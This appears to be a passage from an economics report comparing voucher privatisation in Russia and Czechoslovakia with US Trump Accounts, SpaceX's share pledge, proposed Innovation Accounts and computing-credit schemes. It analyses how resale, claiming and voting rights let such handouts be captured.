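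Prices were low partly because nobody knew whether shareholders' rights would have any force. Ordinary voucher holders also couldn't buy most of the best shares. Each firm's employees could choose among three sets of privileges, and those at nearly three-quarters of firms chose the one that let managers and workers buy 51% of the voting shares before outsiders could bid. Managers and workers paid 1.7 times the firm's July 1992 book value, a price that inflation soon made trivial.

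In Russia, a nurse or pensioner got only a voucher, while an oil worker also got a cheap stake in an oil company. Blasi, Kroumova and Kruse surveyed Russian firms for *Kremlin Capitalism* (1997) and found that insiders held about 65% of the average firm's shares in 1994 and 58% in 1996, while outsiders' share rose from about 21% to 32%.

More than 600 voucher funds collected about 45 million vouchers, nearly a third of the total. Reformers hoped the funds would spread small savers' risks and challenge managers, but a fund with a minority stake could do little against insiders with a majority. Few funds paid worthwhile dividends, and some were frauds. Khoper-Invest, for example, took vouchers and cash by promising extraordinary returns, then collapsed.

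Vouchers only partly explain who later owned Russian industry. In 1995 the government borrowed from a few banks, using its remaining stakes in 12 large companies as collateral, including the oil company Yukos and the metals producer Norilsk Nickel. It never repaid the loans, and the lenders gained the shares through auctions that they largely ran. Guriev and Rachinsky (2005), in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, found that by 2003, 22 owners controlled about 40% of sales in the industries they examined. Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, thinks that the 1995 scheme mattered less than its reputation suggests, and that its main beneficiaries were Soviet-era managers.

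Economists also disagree about Russia's vouchers. Boycko and his co-authors argue that managers and workers already controlled the firms in practice and would have blocked any plan that left them out. On this view, free resale was a strength because it let outside investors build stakes large enough to challenge bad managers. Black, Kraakman and Tarassova (2000), in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*, reply that Russia had no courts or regulators able to protect shareholders, so managers gained more by stripping their firms' assets than by running the firms well.

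Later evidence favours the critics. *The Productivity Effects of Privatization* (Brown, Earle and Telegdy, 2006) estimates that privatisation lowered the productivity of Russian manufacturers by about 3% and raised that of Romanian ones by about 15%. But these estimates cover the whole programme, so they don't show that letting people sell their vouchers did the damage. A ban on selling vouchers would not have changed the insiders' 51% stake.

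Czechoslovakia's ban on selling vouchers provides a rough test of whether such bans prevent capture. From 1992, an adult could pay 1,035 crowns, about a week's wage, for a book of 1,000 points to bid for shares. Private funds then offered to do the bidding, and in the first round people gave them about 72% of the points. The best-known promoter, Viktor Kožený, promised to pay back ten times the price of the book after a year and a day. Banks in which the state still held large stakes set up many of the other big funds.

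Some fund managers and company bosses moved assets out of the firms they controlled, which Czechs called "tunnelling". A Czech court later convicted Kožený of fraud in his absence. *Ownership and the Temptation to Loot* (Cull, Matesová and Shirley, 2002) found signs of such looting in firms privatised by voucher. *Ownership Concentration and Corporate Performance in the Czech Republic* (Claessens and Djankov, 1999) found that firms with more concentrated ownership were more profitable. Both results can hold because a large owner with their own money at stake has less reason to loot than a fund manager who risks other people's. The ban on sales kept people from cashing in their points, but control still passed to a few funds.

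### Investment accounts for American children

Trump Accounts, which Congress created in 2025, opened on 4 July 2026 for Americans under 18. The government adds $1,000 for citizens born from 2025 to 2028. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, and employers' contributions of up to $2,500 count towards that limit. The money goes into funds that track an index of mostly US shares and charge no more than 0.1% a year.

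The accounts matter here because other proposals copy them, though they aren't called an AI dividend. The children own AI companies only as part of the wider market, because Congress excluded any index of a single industry, according to a notice in the Federal Register.

The account rules protect against resale better than against the other two routes to capture. Nobody can withdraw money until the child turns 18, and after that the account follows the rules for retirement savings. Withdrawals for purposes such as education or buying a home are exempt from the 10% penalty that otherwise applies before age 59½. A new adult could still pay the penalty and spend everything, but she would be making that choice herself.

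Claiming the money has gone less well. At first, parents had to open the account themselves. The table combines figures from the IRS's *4 million children have been signed up for Trump Accounts* (2026), InvestmentNews' *Trump Accounts surpass 6 million signups* (2026), Balingit's *Trump Accounts draw 6.5 million sign-ups* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Children with accounts | Children eligible for the $1,000 |
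|---|---|---|
| End of March | Over 4 million | Over 1 million signed up |
| Mid-June | Over 6 million | About 1.4 million signed up |
| Late July | 6.5 million | 1.5 million signed up |
| Early December | Nearly 70 million, over 60 million of them opened automatically | About 1.7 million had received the money |

The 1.4 million in June were 39% of eligible children, according to InvestmentNews. The 1.7 million in December were "roughly a quarter", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Millions Aren’t Claiming Their Kids’ Trump Accounts* (2026). Take-up probably didn't fall that much, because the June percentage implies only 3.6 million eligible children. That is about one year of US births, and eligible births had by then been accumulating for more than 17 months.

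The December figure implies 6.8 million eligible children after 23 months, or about 295,000 a month. At that rate, about 5.2 million were eligible in mid-June, and the 1.4 million sign-ups were only 27% of them. The June count also covers sign-ups, whereas the December count covers money received. The safest reading is that about a quarter of eligible families had acted by June and about the same share by December.

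High earners were more likely to open Trump Accounts. In June, families earning under $200,000 a year had 86% of the accounts but made up about 95% of households with children. Families above $200,000 had 14% of the accounts and made up about 5% of those households, so they signed up at roughly three times the rate of everyone else, though InvestmentNews calls their overrepresentation slight. Gore (2026) reports in *7 Million Trump Accounts Have Been Opened, Administration Says* that families under $200,000 still had 86% of the accounts in late July, when there were 7 million. A single cut-off at $200,000 can't show whether poor families signed up at a lower rate than middle-income ones.

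Adam Michel of the Cato Institute had predicted "a system used primarily by those best equipped to navigate it". One couple Balingit interviewed fits the description. The authorities first rejected their application, and the father spent an hour on a hotline before the account worked. Their baby already had two other investment accounts.

### What automatic enrolment changed

On 1 October the Treasury opened an account for every remaining child with a Social Security number. Almazora (2026) reports in *Treasury sets auto-enrollment rules for Trump Accounts* that officials had estimated sign-ups would stall near 50% without automatic enrollment. They also pointed to Maine, where a similar grant for newborns reached about 40% of families when parents had to apply.

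Automatic enrolment did not deliver the $1,000, however. The rules let the Treasury open an account but not request the payment for a family, so a parent still has to file for it. Relatives and employers can't contribute until an adult has proved their identity and claimed the account. The Treasury had justified the change by saying that no child should miss out "merely because no adult completed an election", according to ABC News' *Trump announces 'historic' enrollment of 70 million children into Trump Accounts* (2026). But a child can still miss the $1,000, the largest payment in the scheme, because no adult filed for it. About 5 million eligible children had yet to receive the money, a total of some $5 billion.

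Michael Dell, the computer billionaire, and his wife Susan gave $250 each to 25 million children through the same accounts, without anyone having to apply. The children were aged 10 or under and lived in areas below a certain income. *Trump Accounts are catching on, but slowly* (Primack, 2026) reports that, according to Dell in late November, over 90% of this money was still unclaimed by parents. However, charities can pay into accounts that no parent has claimed, and EconoTimes reports that more than 27 million accounts held over $9 billion. The Dells' $6.25 billion, the government's $1.7 billion and the $1 billion given by friends and relatives add up to $8.95 billion, almost the same amount. The Dells' money therefore appears to be invested in the children's names already, whether or not their parents know about it.

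In a September survey by Commonwealth, a non-profit group, 55% of eligible parents had heard of Trump Accounts and 5% had opened one, according to EconoTimes. Among parents whose children qualified for the $1,000, 65% had heard of them. Parents claimed fewer than 1% of the automatic accounts in the first week (Paudel, 2026, *60 million children got Trump Accounts*). Claims have since sped up, with nearly a million in the five days before 1 December.

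Low take-up makes an equal payout unequal, but it isn't capture, because the government keeps unclaimed money and no one collects another child's share. Private contributions widen the gap. More than 3 million friends and relatives have added over $1 billion to the accounts, according to Newsroom America's *Friends and Family Contributions to Individual Trump Accounts Top $1 Billion* (2026). The brokerage Schwab estimates that the $1,000 plus the maximum family contribution each year would grow to about $191,000 by age 18, assuming 6% annual growth. The $1,000 alone would grow to about $2,850, and a child whose parents never file would get nothing from the government. Most of the $191,000 is the family's own savings, but the tax advantages rise with the amount saved.

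Fake claims look like a small risk. Each account requires a child's Social Security number, and the claimant has to verify their identity and their authority over the child. A thief who passed these checks would still have to wait up to 18 years for the money, unless they could persuade a custodian to release it early. Most of the money goes uncollected because parents have to apply for it. Making the $1,000 automatic would remove that step without making false claims much more attractive.

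The remaining route to capture is control of the shares' votes, although little is at stake so far. When a child owns units in an index fund, the fund's manager votes the underlying shares. Funds from BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street lead the list on offer, and these managers are already among the largest shareholders of most big American companies. Nine billion dollars adds almost nothing to their holdings, but a scheme that put trillions into index funds would give them much more voting power. They could ask account holders how to vote, but the children can't answer and, if airdrops are any guide, few others would.

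### Two SpaceX shares for every child

In November 2026 SpaceX promised to put one of its shares into each active Trump Account, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised to add another. SpaceX develops AI models as well as rockets, so the pledge is the closest thing yet to a handout of AI shares. In *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*, Lin (2026) calculates that at $127.44 a share, the two shares would be worth about $255 per child, or nearly $18 billion in total if all 70 million accounts qualify.

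The meaning of "active" could change that total a great deal. Musk said that every child in America would receive two shares, but SpaceX hadn't said whether unclaimed accounts count. If it included only the 10 million accounts that parents had opened themselves by October, the gift would be worth about $2.5 billion and would go to the group in which high earners are overrepresented. The rush of claims in late November came just after the pledge, so some parents may have wanted to be sure of qualifying.

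The pledge would spread ownership but hardly any control. SpaceX has 8.25 billion shares with one vote each and 5.33 billion with ten votes each, and Musk controls about 82% of the votes. If all 70 million children received two one-vote shares, they would own

140 million / 13.65 billion ≈ 1.0%

of the company, and their share of the votes would be

140 million / 61.6 billion ≈ 0.2%

Pooling those votes under one trustee would make no practical difference. Like Uniswap's reserve for investors, SpaceX's share structure determined who controlled the company before any child received a share.

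Families who receive SpaceX shares under Musk's pledge can't sell them for five years, or until the end of the year before the child turns 18, if that comes sooner. This protects them from dealers offering quick cash, but they also have to keep a single company's stock whatever happens to it. The price fell about 13% in the five weeks after Musk's first offer (Berkowitz, 2026, *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*). The children can lose only what they were given, but an index fund would have spread the risk.

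Existing shareholders pay for the company's half of the gift, because SpaceX will issue new shares without raising money. Lin estimates that this will dilute their ownership by about 0.5%. Musk owns roughly 45% of SpaceX, so he bears nearly half of that cost, plus the full cost of his own matching shares. He has said he will give another share every year but hasn't explained how. That promise gives tens of millions of families a reason to want SpaceX to do well, which could be worth more to the company than the votes it gives up.

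### Innovation Accounts for adults

Sarah Cannon, a technology investor and former White House adviser, proposes a version for adults in which each person would get perhaps $1,000 or $5,000 in an index of technology stocks. A private firm would manage the money under government oversight, and people could withdraw their gains every couple of years. Cannon (2026), in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, estimates that $1,000 for every adult would cost about $270 billion, or $190 billion if households with more than $500,000 in wealth got nothing. She suggests that AI founders, investors and foundations could pay for a pilot of a million accounts at $5,000 each.

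By her figures, $1,000 invested in the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, would have gained $5,727 over the past decade, a return of 21% a year. She concedes that this may not happen again. At 7% a year, the gain over ten years would be $967.

The rule about cashing out divides each account into money people can spend and money they can't. Someone with $1,000 who earned 7% a year could withdraw about $145 every two years and still have $1,000 invested. After ten years she would have received $724, compared with a gain of $967 if she had withdrawn nothing. No dealer could buy up the original $1,000, and she would still have some cash when she needed it. If the index fell, she could withdraw nothing until it recovered.

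Resale is thus only partly possible, provided the rules also stop people from signing away future gains in return for a loan. The manager would again have control, but at $270 billion the accounts would hold a stake of roughly 1% in the Nasdaq-100 companies, too little to swing many votes unless existing shareholders were closely divided.

The claims process might be the weaker point, depending on who is eligible. Paying every adult requires only a list of adults, and the government could enrol people from tax and benefit records, as it did for stimulus cheques. Cannon also suggests paying only workers in industries where unemployment has reached one and a half times its ten-year average. Officials would then have to establish which industry each applicant had worked in, and self-employed people could exaggerate their claims, as some did to get pandemic unemployment benefits.

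That trigger also undermines part of the case for owning AI stocks, which is that they insure workers against AI. If the technology replaces a translator, the companies that sell it should become more valuable, and her shares would make up some of her lost income. But she has to own the shares before that happens. An account that opens only after her industry has lost jobs would buy at prices that may already reflect the change. Giving everyone an account early costs more, but only early accounts work as insurance.

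### Credits for computing power

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested "universal basic compute" as an alternative to a basic income in cash. Everyone would get a share of a future AI model's computing capacity, which they could use themselves, sell or donate, for instance to cancer research. He hasn't published any rules for it.

Suppose that an AI company sets aside a fraction s of its computing capacity, that the whole capacity would sell for V dollars a year, and that N people share the slice equally. Each person's credit is worth

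s·V/N

EconoTimes puts OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year. If the company set aside a tenth of that, each of 340 million Americans would get credits worth about $15 a year. Dividing the same amount among everyone on Earth would give each person about 60 cents. The idea therefore depends on AI becoming far more valuable, as Altman expects.

If people could resell their computing credits, those with little use for AI would sell to those who needed more than their share, such as some programmers. If reselling were easy, each credit would fetch close to the market price of computing. The scheme would then amount to a cash payment funded by a levy on AI companies, minus whatever the middlemen kept.

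Middlemen would probably keep much of the value of computing credits. Few people would bother to find a buyer for $15 of computing, so an app would offer them, say, $8 a year for permission to sell it. An app with 100 million members would control $1.5 billion of computing a year and collect $700 million more than it paid out. Competing apps would push that margin down, as long as people could switch easily. The Czech funds grew in much the same way, by offering to take over a small and confusing asset.

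The closest existing market is for subsidised AI subscriptions. In 2025 the Indian telecoms company Airtel offered its customers, about 360 million people, a free year of the paid version of Perplexity, an AI search service. Online sellers have advertised promotional codes for subscriptions like this at a small fraction of the list price. The adverts don't show how many codes were sold, but one would expect low prices when recipients have little use for the product and buyers can't be sure the code will keep working.

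Selling a yearly computing credit is less drastic than selling a Russian voucher, because the seller gets another credit the next year. The danger is that people could sign over all their future credits for one payment now. A lock-up, the usual remedy, doesn't suit computing because unused processor time can't be stored. A credit that people had to keep for five years would be a promise of future capacity, and its value would depend on what the company chose to deliver.

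The company that issues computing credits is the party most likely to capture the scheme. If credits buy a fixed amount of text from a particular model, they lose value whenever the company cuts its prices or releases a better model. The company could also slow down the service for people using credits, or make the credits expire. It would save money on every unused credit, so it would have little reason to remind people to use them. Credits for a fixed percentage of capacity would be harder to devalue, but outsiders would need to be able to check the total capacity.

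AI companies would also have a legitimate reason to restrict resale. They try to stop people from using their models for cyberattacks, which is easier when they know who their customers are. A broker who pooled and resold a million people's credits would hide the real users. If the companies banned resale for this reason, light users would be left with credits they didn't want and couldn't sell.

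Fake claims could be a bigger problem here than for the children's accounts, since Altman's "everyone" seems to include people in countries without reliable records. World, the iris-scanning project he co-founded, is an obvious candidate for deciding who gets a credit. It might stop one person from claiming a thousand times, but an operator could still pay poor people to enrol and then sell their credits in bulk, as Idena's puppeteers did with their recruits' tokens. This would be profitable if each person's credits were worth $600 a year, but not if they were worth 60 cents.

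### The case for letting people sell

Each of these restrictions has a downside for the people it protects. Balingit reports that critics complain Trump Accounts do nothing for children in their first years, when they are most likely to be poor or hungry. A parent who can't pay the rent might reasonably prefer $1,000 now to $2,850 in 18 years, but under the rules she can't make that choice. Most airdrop recipients who sold early also did better than those who held on.

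A ban can also lead people to sell in secret. Because Russians could sell vouchers openly, anyone could see that the market price was far below the value of two Volga cars. People who have to sell in secret don't know what others are getting and can't go to court if the buyer doesn't pay.

But a free market would predictably move long-term claims from poorer people to richer ones, even if nobody cheated. Suppose an account pays $100 a year indefinitely. Someone paying 25% interest on a credit card debt would do better to sell it for anything above

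$100 / 0.25 = $400

while an investor who is satisfied with 5% a year would pay up to

$100 / 0.05 = $2,000

Any price in between leaves both of them better off by their own estimates. If many investors compete, the price will be close to $2,000, and it is hard to say that anyone has captured the seller's share, since she has exchanged it for the same value in cash and paid off an expensive debt. If only one dealer is buying, the price may be nearer $400, and the dealer keeps most of the difference on every account. So the number of buyers and sellers' ability to compare offers matter as much as whether selling is legal.

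None of this applies to votes, which small holders give up for almost nothing even when one buyer is collecting a majority. If the shares carried no votes, people could sell them freely without changing who controls the company. This is nearly true of SpaceX's shares already, since the 70 million children would have so few votes to sell.
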